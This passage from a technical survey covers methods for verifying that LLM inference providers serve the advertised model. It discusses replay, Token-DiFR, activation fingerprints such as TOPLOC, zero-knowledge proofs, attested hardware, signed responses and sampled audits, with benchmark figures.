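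A passed test applies only to the prompts, settings and hours it covered, and a provider may treat suspected test traffic differently from other traffic.

None of the methods in this section verifies a bill, because a provider can misreport the number of hidden reasoning tokens without changing the returned text. One-word fingerprints are especially uninformative about billing because they work best with reasoning switched off.

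A customer can test a closed model's endpoint only by comparing it with trusted samples, either from another endpoint or from answers saved earlier. Miao and colleagues compared resellers with OpenAI's and Anthropic's own endpoints, which assumes that the developer is honest. If the developer quietly serves a quantized version to everyone, the reseller's endpoint will still match the developer's. Saved answers can reveal that the developer's endpoint has changed, but not whether the earlier version was the one advertised.

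An outside test cannot establish which model handled a particular call. Suppose a bank wants to know whether the advertised model wrote the reply that led it to refuse a loan. Either the advertised model or a cheaper one could have written it, perhaps with slightly different probabilities. Over thousands of replies, such differences add up to strong evidence about the endpoint as a whole, but a single reply is almost always compatible with both models. Even an endpoint that passes the test could have sent the bank's request to another model, because a test of 250 calls would almost never detect that 1% of requests were being diverted.

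## Recomputing individual calls

A verifier with a trusted copy of the model can check a particular call by appending the provider's answer to the prompt, running the whole text through the copy, and comparing the results with what the provider returned. A bank that wants to know which model wrote a certain reply can then examine that reply instead of drawing conclusions from hundreds of others. How much the bank learns depends on the length of the reply and on what the provider recorded while generating it.

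### One pass over a finished answer

In a replay, the copy processes the provider's tokens instead of generating its own. At each position, it computes the logits for the next token from the same preceding text that the provider's model received. If the copy generated its own answer, it could produce a different token even when the provider is honest. The two texts would then diverge, and the logits after that point would not be comparable.

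Replay also takes less computing time than the original call, which ran the model once per token. Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025) explain in *TOPLOC* that these runs are slow because the chip has to keep moving data in from memory. Once the answer exists, the hardware can process all its tokens in a single pass, called prefill. According to Karvonen and colleagues, prefill often has 3 to 5 times the throughput of generation.

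### When the numbers match exactly

The strictest comparison requires identical bits. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that ordinary serving software meets this requirement more often than its reputation suggests. He repeated the same computations on various rented Nvidia GPUs and got identical results as long as he kept the GPU type, software versions, quantization format, division of work between GPUs and batch size the same. The number of other requests in the batch affected the result, but their content did not. The one exception was a routine for certain quantized models that adds numbers in whatever order the chip's threads finish.

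Changing the GPU type is enough to break the match. In *EigenAI* (2026), two machines with H100 GPUs produced identical logits and tokens in all 10,000 runs, but an A100's logits differed from an H100's by about 10⁻⁷. Cankaya's solution is a program that imitates the rounding of several GPU types on an ordinary processor. He used it to reproduce every bit of a full pass through Qwen3 4B, a small model. The provider would only have to record the batch size at each step and disclose its hardware and software.

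One-pass replay may also fail to reproduce the original bits, because prefill groups additions differently from generation. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) give the example of a request that reads 100 tokens and then generates 50, which groups its sums differently from a request that reads all 150 at once. They encountered the problem in reinforcement learning, where a training program recomputes the probabilities of text the model has already written, much as a verifier does. With standard settings, only 1.0 to 47.7% of tokens matched bit for bit. A verifier who wants identical bits from unmodified software therefore has to repeat the generation step by step, which loses the speed of prefill.

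Batch-invariant kernels remove most of these differences. These are GPU routines that give a request the same output bits whatever else is in the batch. The two most widely used open serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, both offer a mode that uses them, but these modes are slow. Xin and colleagues measured them on Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, using four H100s. Compared with standard settings, SGLang's mode took 1.59 to 6.34 times as long per output token, depending on the load, and vLLM's took 2.83 to 10.3 times as long.

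Much of this slowdown is avoidable. The modes are slow because they keep a single conservative kernel for each operation. Many faster kernels are also batch-invariant, and results change only because the software chooses between them according to the batch. Detent, built by Xin and colleagues, fixes those choices in advance for the expected workload. It took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as standard settings, and a training program that used the same kernels and choices matched every recomputed probability bit for bit. *BlockLock* (2026) instead fixes the shape of the batch, and slowed two smaller Qwen models by 5.4 to 6.9%. In *LLM-42* (2026), the server generates tokens at full speed, replays them in fixed-size windows, and releases them to the user only after this check. If the replay gives a different result, the server rolls back.

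These results make exact replay practical for a provider that wants to offer it, but only to a verifier with matching hardware and software. Exact replay needs identical kernels, and *Vosti* (2026) points out that the scheduler and cache must also supply those kernels with the same input. A customer comparing companies that use different hardware still needs a more tolerant test.

### Token-DiFR, step by step

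Token-DiFR, a test that Karvonen and colleagues published in November 2025, relies on the random seed. At temperatures above zero, a model can produce many different valid answers, but a provider that has to use an agreed seed has almost no choice about which one to return. In honest runs of the three models tested, the provider and the verifier usually picked the same token at least 98% of the time.

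The verifier begins by computing the logits $\ell_i$ for each position with one prefill pass. The seed gives the random number $g_i$ that the provider should have added for each token. These numbers follow the Gumbel distribution, chosen because picking the largest sum $\ell_i + T g_i$ then selects each token with exactly the probability the model gave it. The verifier's own pick, $\hat t$, is the token with the largest sum. If the provider returned the token $t^*$, its score is the gap between the two sums:

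$$\delta = (\ell_{\hat t} + T g_{\hat t}) - (\ell_{t^*} + T g_{t^*}).$$

Suppose the vocabulary has three words and the temperature is 1.

| Token | Verifier's logit | Random number | Sum | Score if the provider returned it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | 2.0 | 0.1 | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| green | 1.5 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 0 |
| blue | 0.2 | −0.3 | −0.1 | 2.3 |

The verifier would have picked "green", but an honest provider might still have returned "red". If the provider's hardware computed logits of 2.06 for "red" and 1.44 for "green", its sums were 2.16 and 2.14, so "red" was slightly higher. "Blue" is much harder to explain, because rounding would have had to move the logits by more than 2.

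The verifier cannot tell from the score of 0.1 for "red" what caused the mismatch. A quantized copy with logits of 2.4 and 1.3 would also have picked "red" and received the same score, because the score depends only on the verifier's logits and the token returned. Quantized and honest copies differ in the frequency and size of the mismatches they cause, so the verifier has to average the scores of many tokens.

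Before averaging, the verifier clips the scores, which means replacing any score above a maximum $\Delta_{\max}$ with that maximum:

$$s = \min(\delta, \Delta_{\max}).$$

Clipping scores at a maximum of 1 would make "blue" count as 1 instead of 2.3. This prevents one extreme score from dominating the average. It also gives a finite score to tokens that the verifier's top-k or top-p filter would have excluded, whose scores would otherwise be infinite.

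The maximum and the alarm threshold both come from honest runs. Karvonen and colleagues used half their tokens for this calibration and half for testing. For detecting quantization, they recommend a maximum that 99.9% of honest scores fall below. For rare bugs, they recommend a higher one, at 99.999%, because the evidence is then in the few large scores. Choosing the maximum well could reduce the number of tokens the test needed more than fivefold.

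For Llama-3.1-8B, about 99% of tokens from honest runs matched the verifier's pick, compared with 92% from a 4-bit copy. A 300-token answer would therefore contain about 3 mismatches if the provider was honest and 24 if it used the 4-bit copy. With only ten tokens, a verifier would often see no mismatch in either case.

### Fingerprints of the activations

Tokens are weak evidence because most of them match even when the provider runs the wrong model. Activations then differ slightly at every position, and a provider can save some of them during generation for the verifier to compare with its own. The full set is too large to send. For Llama-3.1-8B, the last layer alone produces 4,096 numbers per token, or 8,192 bytes. Activation-DiFR and TOPLOC, from Ong and colleagues' paper of the same name, compress these numbers into a fingerprint.

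Activation-DiFR does this with a random projection. The provider and the verifier use a shared seed to generate the same matrix $P$, which turns a long list of activations $a$ into a short list $f = Pa$ of, say, eight numbers. The provider sends $f$. The verifier replays the call, applies the same matrix to its own activations $\hat a$, and computes the distance between the two fingerprints:

$$d = \lVert Pa - P\hat a \rVert_2.$$

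The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma guarantees that random projections approximately preserve distances. Nearby activations therefore have nearby fingerprints, and distant activations almost always have distant ones. The provider doesn't have to share its sampling seed, but it must modify its software to save the fingerprints.

TOPLOC keeps only the 128 largest activations of the last layer, once every 32 tokens. Ong and colleagues chose the largest because rounding affects small values more. When two large numbers nearly cancel, the small remainder may be mostly rounding error. TOPLOC uses a locality-sensitive hash, a short code computed from data in a way that keeps similar inputs comparable. An ordinary cryptographic hash would not work here because changing one bit of the input changes the whole code.

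The hash is a polynomial that encodes the positions and values of the largest activations. Suppose the two largest are at positions 2 and 4, with values 5 and 9. The line $y = 2x + 1$ passes through both points, so the provider can send the coefficients 2 and 1 instead of the positions and values. A verifier whose largest activations are also at positions 2 and 4 puts these positions into the formula and recovers 5 and 9. If the verifier's largest activations are at positions 2 and 7, the formula gives 15 for position 7, which is unlikely to match the value there. With 128 activations, the polynomial has 128 coefficients of two bytes each. Ong and colleagues calculate it in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as on a clock, to avoid rounding. The fingerprint takes 258 bytes per 32 tokens, or about 8 bytes per token.

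The verifier then compares the recovered values with its own. Computers store each value in a form of scientific notation, with an exponent for its size and a mantissa for its digits. TOPLOC rejects the answer if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the mantissas differ too much on average.

In Ong and colleagues' experiments, honest runs on different GPUs and with different software never had more than 28 mismatched exponents. A hidden instruction to praise tacos produced at least 67, and a different model at least 125. TOPLOC made no errors in these tests, but Ong and colleagues had chosen its thresholds from the same statistics on honest runs, which partly explains the absence of false alarms. They also found that the margin between 8-bit and 16-bit computation was small. *TensorCommitments* (2026), which proposes a rival method, tested TOPLOC against three ways for a provider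 to cut costs, including 4-bit computation billed as 16-bit. TOPLOC's detection rates for the three were 73%, 97% and 62%.

Both methods require the verifier to run the full model. *SVIP* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by training a small network that can solve a particular task only with activations from the claimed model. The provider returns a compressed vector of activations, and the customer checks in less than 0.01 seconds whether it solves the task for that prompt. The method wrongly rejected 3.49% of honest calls on average and accepted fewer than 3% of calls to smaller models. It needs a secret that the provider doesn't know. If the method doesn't use one, a provider can compute a passing vector without running any language model, an attack that succeeded 99.9% of the time. Ong and colleagues object that a provider might learn the secret by signing up as a customer. The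 provider also computes the vector from the prompt alone, so it could process the prompt with the claimed model and write the answer with another.

### How many tokens each test needs

Karvonen and colleagues tested their methods on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B. They generated answers of up to 512 tokens to 2,000 prompts in each of nine configurations. The reference configuration ran vLLM on an H200 GPU with 16-bit numbers and a temperature of 1. Four other honest configurations used A100 GPUs, divided the model between four GPUs, or ran it with the Hugging Face software. The remaining four each deviated in one way, using 4-bit weights, an 8-bit (FP8) cache, a temperature of 1.1 or the wrong seed. The cache stores intermediate results for earlier tokens so that the model doesn't have to recompute them. The paper reports about a million tokens per configuration,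 but its tables show between 0.4 and 0.8 million.

The headline figure for Token-DiFR, an AUC above 0.999 for 4-bit weights after 300 tokens, covers all thresholds, including those with many false alarms. A verifier who can tolerate only a few false alarms should look at the AUC for false-positive rates below 1%, which Karvonen and colleagues also report. On this scale, too, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models, Token-DiFR had these scores:

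| Deviation | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 3,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4-bit weights | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 8-bit cache | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Temperature 1.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

For the two smaller models, detecting the 8-bit cache typically took between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens. This still improves on comparing distributions of text, since the rank-based test could not reliably detect 8-bit copies.

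Activation-DiFR needs far fewer tokens. For 4-bit weights in the same model, its score was 0.985 after two tokens and 1.00 after four. For the 8-bit cache, it reached 0.998 after 16 tokens.

These fingerprints are small when the verifier's hardware matches the provider's. To detect the 8-bit cache with an AUC of 0.999 at false-positive rates below 1%, Activation-DiFR needed 0.31 bytes per token for Llama-3.1-8B and TOPLOC needed 0.63. When the provider ran Qwen3-30B-A3B on an A100 and the verifier replayed it on an H200, they needed 7.25 and 32 bytes. Token-DiFR adds no data to the response because it checks the tokens themselves.

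### Honest hardware that looks dishonest

Token-DiFR failed to detect the wrong temperature because of which runs the verifier counted as honest. Karvonen and colleagues pooled runs on different GPUs for the table above. The next table gives the share of Qwen3-30B-A3B's tokens that matched when they replayed each run on an H200 with vLLM.

| Run | Honest? | Matching tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Same setup as the verifier | Yes | 99.9% |
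| Temperature 1.1 | No | 99% |
| Four H200s | Yes | 98% |
| A100 | Yes | 97% |
| 8-bit cache | No | 96% |
| Hugging Face software | Yes | 95% |
| 4-bit weights | No | 93% |
| Wrong seed | No | 85% |

The run with the wrong temperature used the same type of GPU as the verifier, so it had almost no hardware noise. Its tokens matched more often than those from an honest A100 run, so no threshold on the average score can accept the honest run and reject the one with the wrong temperature.

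One of the two simulated sampling bugs also escaped detection. This bug made the software ignore the logits in 1% of cases and pick one of the top two tokens at random. But when Karvonen and colleagues instead set all but the largest 0.01% of scores to zero before averaging, they detected the bug perfectly with 10,000 tokens.

Karvonen and colleagues left the Hugging Face run out of the main pool because its scores were too similar to those of the 8-bit cache. When they included it, the 8-bit cache also became hard to detect, though 4-bit weights and wrong seeds were still easy to catch. The exclusion is defensible, but it means that a company running Hugging Face's software in good faith could fail the test. The authors leave the user to decide whether such a difference is acceptable.

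They are unsure whether the mixture-of-experts design or the serving software causes the variation in this model. Later work suggests that the design doesn't prevent exact replay. When Xin and colleagues compared 18 tuned settings for the expert layers of the same model, all 18 produced the same bits as the setting in SGLang's deterministic mode. Detent made the whole model batch-invariant on H100s. Differences between GPU types remain, but these results suggest that the choice of serving software is the first cause to check.

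The most effective remedy is to match the provider's setup. When the verifier used the same GPU type, software and division of work between GPUs, Token-DiFR detected even the wrong temperature within a few thousand tokens. The test is therefore much more sensitive if the provider discloses its hardware for each call. A verifier without this information can also measure cross-entropy alongside Token-DiFR, which shows how improbable the returned tokens are under the claimed model. Cross-entropy detected the wrong temperature even with pooled hardware, because a higher temperature produces more improbable tokens.

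Cross-entropy needs no seed, but it is a poor substitute for Token-DiFR when the provider is dishonest. It needs about 5 to 10 times as many samples to detect some deviations, including quantization, and it is easy to fool. When Karvonen and colleagues lowered a quantized model's temperature until its average cross-entropy matched the honest model's, detection by cross-entropy fell almost to chance, while Token-DiFR still worked.

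### Reconstructing an answer and proving how it was generated

A matching activation fingerprint proves that someone ran the claimed model over the text, but not that the model generated it. A provider could write an advertisement by hand, run the claimed model over it once, and send fingerprints that match perfectly. Karvonen and colleagues say such evidence proves "reconstructability" rather than "generation authenticity".

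In the wrong-seed experiment, the software picked different tokens but computed the activations correctly. Activation-DiFR scored 0.51 on this deviation after 16 tokens, which is about chance, while Token-DiFR detected it almost perfectly after 100 tokens.

A provider could exploit this gap for profit. Ong and colleagues describe one that writes the answer with a small model, then runs the large model over it to produce fingerprints. Karvonen and colleagues argue that this gains nothing because the provider still bears the cost of the correct model. Their argument holds for memory and when the small model is only modestly cheaper, but not when it is much cheaper, because processing existing text (prefill) costs less than generating it. If the small model costs a tenth as much to run and prefill costs a quarter as much as generation, the fraud costs 35% as much as an honest call.

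*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes training a model on computers that belong to strangers. The project's validators used TOPLOC to check the computation and separate checks for the sampling and the plausibility of the data. They could save work by checking only a random selection of the answers, because participants did not know which ones the validators would check.

Token-DiFR covers sampling because the returned tokens must match those determined by the seed. This works only if the verifier sets the seed before the call, because a provider that could choose it afterwards might try many seeds and report the one that best fitted the answer it wanted to give. Even with an agreed seed, the provider has some freedom wherever two tokens have nearly equal sums. Cankaya worries that an operator could hide messages in these choices. He is considering agreements between rival countries to limit AI development,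 where an inspector might need the bit-exact version.

Token evidence is also limited because it usually concerns a batch. Suppose a verifier combines 20 answers of 500 tokens each, and a 4-bit copy wrote one of them. The copy's effect on the average is a twentieth of what it would be if it had written them all, so the verifier could easily miss it. A clean result is therefore evidence that the provider generally runs the right configuration, but not that it handled each of the 20 calls correctly.

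The length of the reply therefore matters a lot to the bank. Replaying a reply of several hundred tokens with its seed could reveal that a 4-bit copy produced it. Replaying a one-word "refuse" would provide almost no evidence, because many models would produce the same word. Even with the wrong seed, 76% of Llama-3.1-8B's tokens matched. An activation fingerprint of that one word would be much stronger evidence of which model ran, but the bank would still need the seed to check that the model produced the word. For critical uses, Karvonen and colleagues recommend combining the two methods.

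### Weights, seeds and sampling code

The two DiFR methods and TOPLOC all need the model's weights, so customers can use them only with open-weight models. A company that keeps its weights secret can still replay its own traffic, for instance to look for faults like Anthropic's dropped tokens.

To check sampling, the verifier also needs the seed and the exact procedure that turns logits into tokens. vLLM accepts a seed with each request and its code is public, so Token-DiFR works with unmodified vLLM. Hugging Face's software instead divides the range from 0 to 1 into segments sized by the tokens' probabilities, draws one random number, and returns the token whose segment contains it. The verifier then needs a different score, based on how close the number fell to the returned token's segment. Karvonen and colleagues recommend that providers agree on a standard procedure, which would typically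 take a few dozen lines of code.

Seeds don't matter if customers request answers at temperature zero, because the verifier then only has to check whether the provider returned the most probable token. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues audited five public endpoints for Llama-3.1-8B this way, using about 500,000 tokens from each. Groq's score fell between those of the 16-bit reference model and a copy with an 8-bit cache, which is consistent with the near-16-bit service it advertised. SiliconFlow's score was consistent with the 8-bit model it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra scored further from the reference. Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older chat template, which probably explains much of their difference from the reference.

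A customer can carry out this audit alone. In *From Models to Services*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) reviewed 50 defences for AI services and found that customers need the provider's cooperation to adopt any of the cryptographic or hardware protections against it. But a dishonest provider could evade the audit by running the full model at temperature zero and a cheaper one for everything else.

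Speculative decoding complicates replay further. To save time, a small draft model proposes several tokens and the large model checks them together. The large model may accept a token, reject it and draw a replacement from an adjusted distribution, or add a bonus token after accepting them all. Each case uses random numbers differently. Karvonen and colleagues sketch a procedure in which the provider records which case applied to each token, and the verifier replays the text through both models. They did not test it, and other variants of speculative decoding would need their own procedures.

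No study from 2026 has closed this gap, though two offer useful methods. *Speculative Decoding Is Less Speculative Than You Think* (2026) describes a system that calculates each random number from the request's seed and the token's position in the text. Any GPU can then reproduce the number, however many drafts the model rejected. The system is designed for speed, but a verifier could use the same rule. *Testing Processor Contracts in Speculative Decoding Engines* (2026) presents a test that needs neither the seed nor a record of which tokens the large model accepted. The test requires many draws from a tiny model, so it can find faults in the serving software but cannot check a customer's call.

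## Proofs, attested hardware and signed records

A company that keeps its weights secret can't let customers replay calls on a reference copy, but it can give them a mathematical proof about the computation, a report signed by the chip about the software loaded on it, or a signed record of the request and the answer. Zhou and colleagues compared seven groups of standards and regulations and found that none covers the integrity of the service from the customer's side, so providers have little outside pressure to offer such evidence.

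### Committing to data without revealing it

Several of these methods begin with a commitment, a short code that fixes a piece of data without revealing it. The provider joins the data $m$ to a random number $r$, puts both through a cryptographic hash, and publishes the result:

$$c = \mathrm{Hash}(m \,\|\, r).$$

The provider cannot later find other data that gives the same code. The random number prevents outsiders from guessing $m$ and confirming the guess by hashing it. If a company publishes a commitment to its model's weights on release day, customers can check that later evidence concerns those weights.

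A Merkle tree is a commitment that lets the provider reveal one value out of many. The provider hashes each value, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single hash, the root, remains. To reveal a value, the provider sends it and the neighbouring hash at each level of the tree, and the verifier recomputes the root. For a million values, the provider sends 20 neighbouring hashes.

Anyone can hash the published weights of an open model and compare the result with the provider's commitment. With a proprietary model, customers learn only that the weights stay the same from one call to the next. They still have to trust the provider that these are the weights it advertised.

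### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a customer verify that an answer came from the model the provider committed to, without revealing anything else about the model's weights. The provider commits to the weights once and computes a proof for each call. The customer then runs a short program that checks the proof against the request and the answer.

Verification can be much cheaper than repeating the computation because random checks expose false results. Most of the work in a language model is matrix multiplication. Suppose the provider claims that

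$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix}.$$

Once the provider has fixed $C$, the claimed product of the matrices $A$ and $B$, the verifier picks a random vector, say $v=(1,10)$, and compares $A(Bv)$ with $Cv$. In this example, both equal $(239, 543)$. If the provider had claimed 51 instead of 50 for the last entry of $C$, $Cv$ would have been $(239, 553)$, which doesn't match $A(Bv)$. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, this check takes about 50 million multiplications, while computing the product directly takes about 69 billion. A false result passes only if the error happens to cancel out when multiplied by the random vector, which is very unlikely when the vector's entries come from a large range.

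Proof systems for whole models extend this idea to customers who can't see the weights and so can't multiply by them. The provider expresses the steps of the computation as equations between polynomials and commits to the polynomials. The verifier then checks the equations at random points. Two different polynomials of degree $d$ agree at no more than $d$ points, so a false equation almost always fails. To keep the weights secret, the provider must also mask the values it sends with random numbers.

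A proof covers only the computation that its designers specified. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) notes that to certify a requested call, the proof's statement must tie together the model, the input and the computation. For example, a proof about the logits alone leaves the provider free to return any token. If the statement is complete, customers need to trust only the cryptography and its implementation.

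Generating a proof takes the provider extra computing time. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual overhead at a thousandfold or more, because every elementary step of the model requires computationally intensive cryptographic operations. zkLLM, a 2024 system, took close to 15 minutes to prove one forward pass of a 13-billion-parameter model. When Anchuri and colleagues ran its public code on Llama-2-7B with a consumer graphics card, generating the proof took 388 seconds and verifying it took 2.4 seconds.

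Provers have since become faster. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* reports that a current system for whole generated answers proves 86 to 174 tokens per minute on one machine, so a 500-token answer would take about three to six minutes. *Sable* (2026) took 92 seconds to prove a call of about 4,000 tokens to a 64-layer model, excluding about 24 minutes of compilation that each machine has to do once. Only 16 of those tokens were generated, so its speed is not comparable with the first system's. *Sable*'s zero-knowledge mode has not been built yet, so a company with secret weights would have to wait for it.

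Some published proving times are projections. *NanoZK* (2026) gives a time of about two minutes for GPT-2, a small model from 2019, but labels it a projection. Its developers had measured only much smaller components, on ordinary processors.

According to *IMMACULATE*, zkLLM and similar older systems also work only with integer arithmetic, which is inefficient on modern GPUs. A provider would have to serve a modified version of its model to prove anything about it. Such proofs are therefore impractical for ordinary chat traffic, but a bank that wants evidence about one disputed loan decision could wait several minutes for one, if the provider had built the system in advance.

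### What the chip attests

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor whose contents the machine's operator cannot read or change. Attestation is a signed statement from the hardware about what it has loaded there. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, describe how to build a model endpoint this way:

1. The provider starts a protected virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor and connects it to an Nvidia GPU with a matching protected mode. The connection between the two is encrypted.
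2. The hardware measures the software as it starts, which means that it hashes the core of the operating system, its startup files and its settings. A program in the startup files then verifies the disk, and the model-serving program verifies the hash of the weights.
3. The serving program creates a pair of cryptographic keys inside the protected area. The private key never leaves it.
4. The chip signs a report that links the measurement to the public key.
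5. The customer checks the chip's signature against the manufacturer's certificate, compares the measurement with one worked out from the published source code, and makes sure that the connection uses the key in the report.

The provider must publish the serving software for customers to inspect it, but can keep the weights private. The encrypted connection ends inside the protected area, so the provider cannot alter requests or answers in transit. Any hidden prompt or filter would have to be in the published software, unless that software fetches instructions from elsewhere. Attestation can therefore help customers check for undisclosed additions to a model, which black-box tests often miss.

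Attestation does not test whether the software works properly. It would not have caught the compiler fault that made Anthropic's servers drop the most probable token, because the chip would have correctly reported the faulty program. It also describes the machine and keeps no record of individual calls.

Cai and colleagues point out that this method moves the customer's trust from the provider to the hardware manufacturer. Researchers have continued to find weaknesses in the hardware since 2025. Attacks that require physical access to a server matter especially here, because the provider, or the data centre it rents from, has that access.

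To measure the cost, they ran Llama-3-8B on a single H100 GPU with and without protection.

| Measurement | Simultaneous requests | Unprotected | Protected | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay before the first token | 1 | 65 ms | 71 ms | 9.2% |
| Delay before the first token | 64 | 68 ms | 79 ms | 16.2% |
| Tokens per second | 1 | 117 | 99 | 15.4% |
| Tokens per second | 64 | 971 | 943 | 2.9% |

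A busy provider would care most about the last row, since it serves many customers at once and charges by the token.

*IMMACULATE* gives a higher overhead of about 20% on the same type of GPU, citing a 2025 paper by Tan and colleagues on faster encryption for confidential model services. Neither source explains the difference, but the workload is a likely cause. Protection adds work mainly when data passes between the processor and the GPU, because the hardware must encrypt it. An 8-billion-parameter model fits comfortably in an H100's memory, so little data has to move during a call. A service that often moves weights or cached results in and out of the GPU would have a higher overhead. The load matters too, since 20% is not far from the 15.4% that Cai and colleagues measured with a single request. A provider should measure the overhead on its own traffic before relying on the 2.9%.

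The hardware may be the larger expense. Protected GPU modes are available only on certain Nvidia chips, and *IMMACULATE* notes that companies running models on Google's, Amazon's or Huawei's chips would have to redesign their systems.

### Signing the request and the answer

A digital signature takes much less computation than a proof. The provider signs the data with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the data has not changed. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) proposes adding such a signature to existing model endpoints. It adds one field to the response and leaves the rest unchanged.

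The signature binds a hash of the request as the customer sent it, including the model name, to a hash of the complete answer. The customer recomputes both hashes and compares them with the signed values. The customer can also include a random number in the request so that nobody can pass off an old signed answer as new.

Gateways sometimes change a request for good reason, such as to add a tracking number, so customers can choose which fields the signature covers and can require that certain fields remain absent. A trusted intermediary that rewrites a request or an answer adds its own signed receipt, which links the hashes from before and after the change.

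Many endpoints stream their answers piece by piece, so AEX links the pieces in a chain. If $H_i$ is the hash of the $i$-th piece together with its position, then

$$\mathrm{chain}_i=\mathrm{Hash}(\mathrm{chain}_{i-1}\,\|\,H_i).$$

The chain starts from the hash of the request. Removing, inserting or reordering a piece changes every later value, and an answer that breaks off early lacks the final signature. The provider can also sign intermediate values, so a customer can check that the part received before an interruption is genuine.

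A valid signature doesn't show that the right model ran. A provider could receive a request for its best model, run a cheaper one, and sign the result. The signature would be valid because the provider did return that answer to that request. Guan says that AEX doesn't prove which weights ran or that there was no hidden prompt, and that it doesn't protect against a dishonest signer.

The method is more useful against dishonest resellers. Guan cites an audit that identified 17 unofficial services whose endpoints appeared in 187 research papers. Of the endpoints tested, 45.83% failed a check of the model's identity. A reseller can't forge the developer's signature, and if it changes the model named in the request to a cheaper one before forwarding it, the signed hash won't match the request the customer sent. The customer has to accept only signatures made with the developer's key, because a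 reseller could produce a valid signature with its own key.

A signed record is also useful in a later dispute, because the bank could use it to prove what the provider returned when asked about the loan.

Checking the signature took a median of 0.5 to 1.5 milliseconds in Guan's prototype, which ran on one computer with a simulated provider. The check therefore takes little computation, but the prototype did not test performance across real networks. Guan also suggests combining signatures with attested hardware. If the signing key exists only inside the hardware's protected area, the attestation report identifies the software, and the signature ties a particular answer to that software.

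### Proving how far the logits drifted

*IMMACULATE*, from February 2026, avoids most of the overhead of proofs by requiring them for only a few randomly chosen requests. It also tolerates rounding, because the provider only has to prove how far its logits were from those of the full-precision model, not that it reproduced a computation exactly.

The provider first publishes a commitment to the full-precision weights. During each call, its software records the logits used to choose each token. For mixture-of-experts models, it also records which parts of the model handled each token. The customer receives the answer with a commitment to the logits and the random seed. The records take up about one kilobyte per token even for the largest open models, and the provider can delete them if no audit follows within a set time.

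An auditor sends requests that look like any other customer's. The auditor reveals its identity and demands a proof only after receiving an answer. By then the provider has committed itself, so it can't rerun the request on the right model and pretend it used that model from the start.

The proof makes the full-precision model follow the original run's choices, as in a replay. At each step, it measures the distance between the two sets of probabilities. One such measure is the total variation distance:

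$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q)=\tfrac12\sum_i |p_i-q_i|.$$

If the provider's model gave three candidates probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%, and the reference gives them 60%, 30% and 10%, the distance is half of 7 + 6 + 1 percentage points, or 0.07. The distances from all steps form the logit distance distribution. The auditor sees this distribution but not the weights or the logits.

The proof also confirms that each token follows from the committed logits and seed. This makes it harder to write an answer with a cheap model and then run the expensive one over it. Activation fingerprints alone do not prevent this. However, the provider draws the seed itself, so it has some freedom to try several.

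Large distances are rare in honest runs. The following table shows the share of steps at which the distance exceeded 0.1.

| Claimed model | Honest 16-bit run | 8-bit run | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 0.017% | 1.7% | 11% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.17% | 4.8% | 28% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.074% | 5.5% | not tested |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 0.0066% | 1.6% | not tested |

The auditor flags an answer if too many of its steps exceed a chosen distance. This test detected between 42% and 99% of answers from a smaller model, depending on the model and the type of question, but only 1.3% to 10.3% of answers computed in 8-bit precision. The 8-bit rates are low because the thresholds are set to flag about 5% of quantized answers in a calibration run and as few honest ones as possible. Even a 1.3% detection rate is enough to expose a provider that quantizes a tenth of its traffic if the auditor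 checks a few thousand requests.

The paper estimates the false-positive rate at less than 1 in 100,000. None of the honest answers in the experiments were flagged, but there were only a few thousand. The estimate comes from a statistical model of how often extreme distances occur, so it is less certain than a measured rate would be.

Recording and committing to the logits reduced the provider's throughput by 0.3 to 1.0%. The claim of about 1% overhead is based on this figure, which excludes the proofs. In the prototype, a proof took 400 to 900 times as long as the original call on a GPU, so a ten-second call would need about one to two and a half hours of proving. Proofs add little to the service's total computation only because audits are so rare.

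The prototype produced these proofs by recomputing the audited calls inside a protected area of an Intel processor, rather than with zero-knowledge cryptography, and relied on hardware attestation to authenticate the result. The design therefore needs no protected GPUs, but the version tested still requires trust in a chipmaker. A purely cryptographic version would have to prove a full-precision run of the model, and how much computation that would take is unknown.

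The security argument assumes that the provider cheats to save money and does so on at least 10% of requests. Such a provider might try to commit to invented logits that are closer to the reference than its own. *IMMACULATE* argues that this can't help, because producing closer logits within the same budget would mean running a better model, which the provider would then use. The argument is reasonable for a provider cutting costs, but one with another motive might behave differently. The intervention planned for Claude Fable 5, for example, would have affected about 0.03% of traffic, far below the 10% that the analysis assumes.

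### Checking one path through the network

Anchuri and colleagues reduce the overhead further by checking only a small part of each computation. Their protocol starts with a published commitment to the weights. When the provider answers a request, it also uses a Merkle tree to commit to the trace, which is the complete list of activations. The verifier then picks a random path through the network, from one output number back to the input, and the provider reveals the weights and activations along it.

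At each point on the path, the verifier checks whether the activation follows from the ones that feed into it:

$$a_j=\phi\Big(\sum_i w_{ij}a_i\Big).$$

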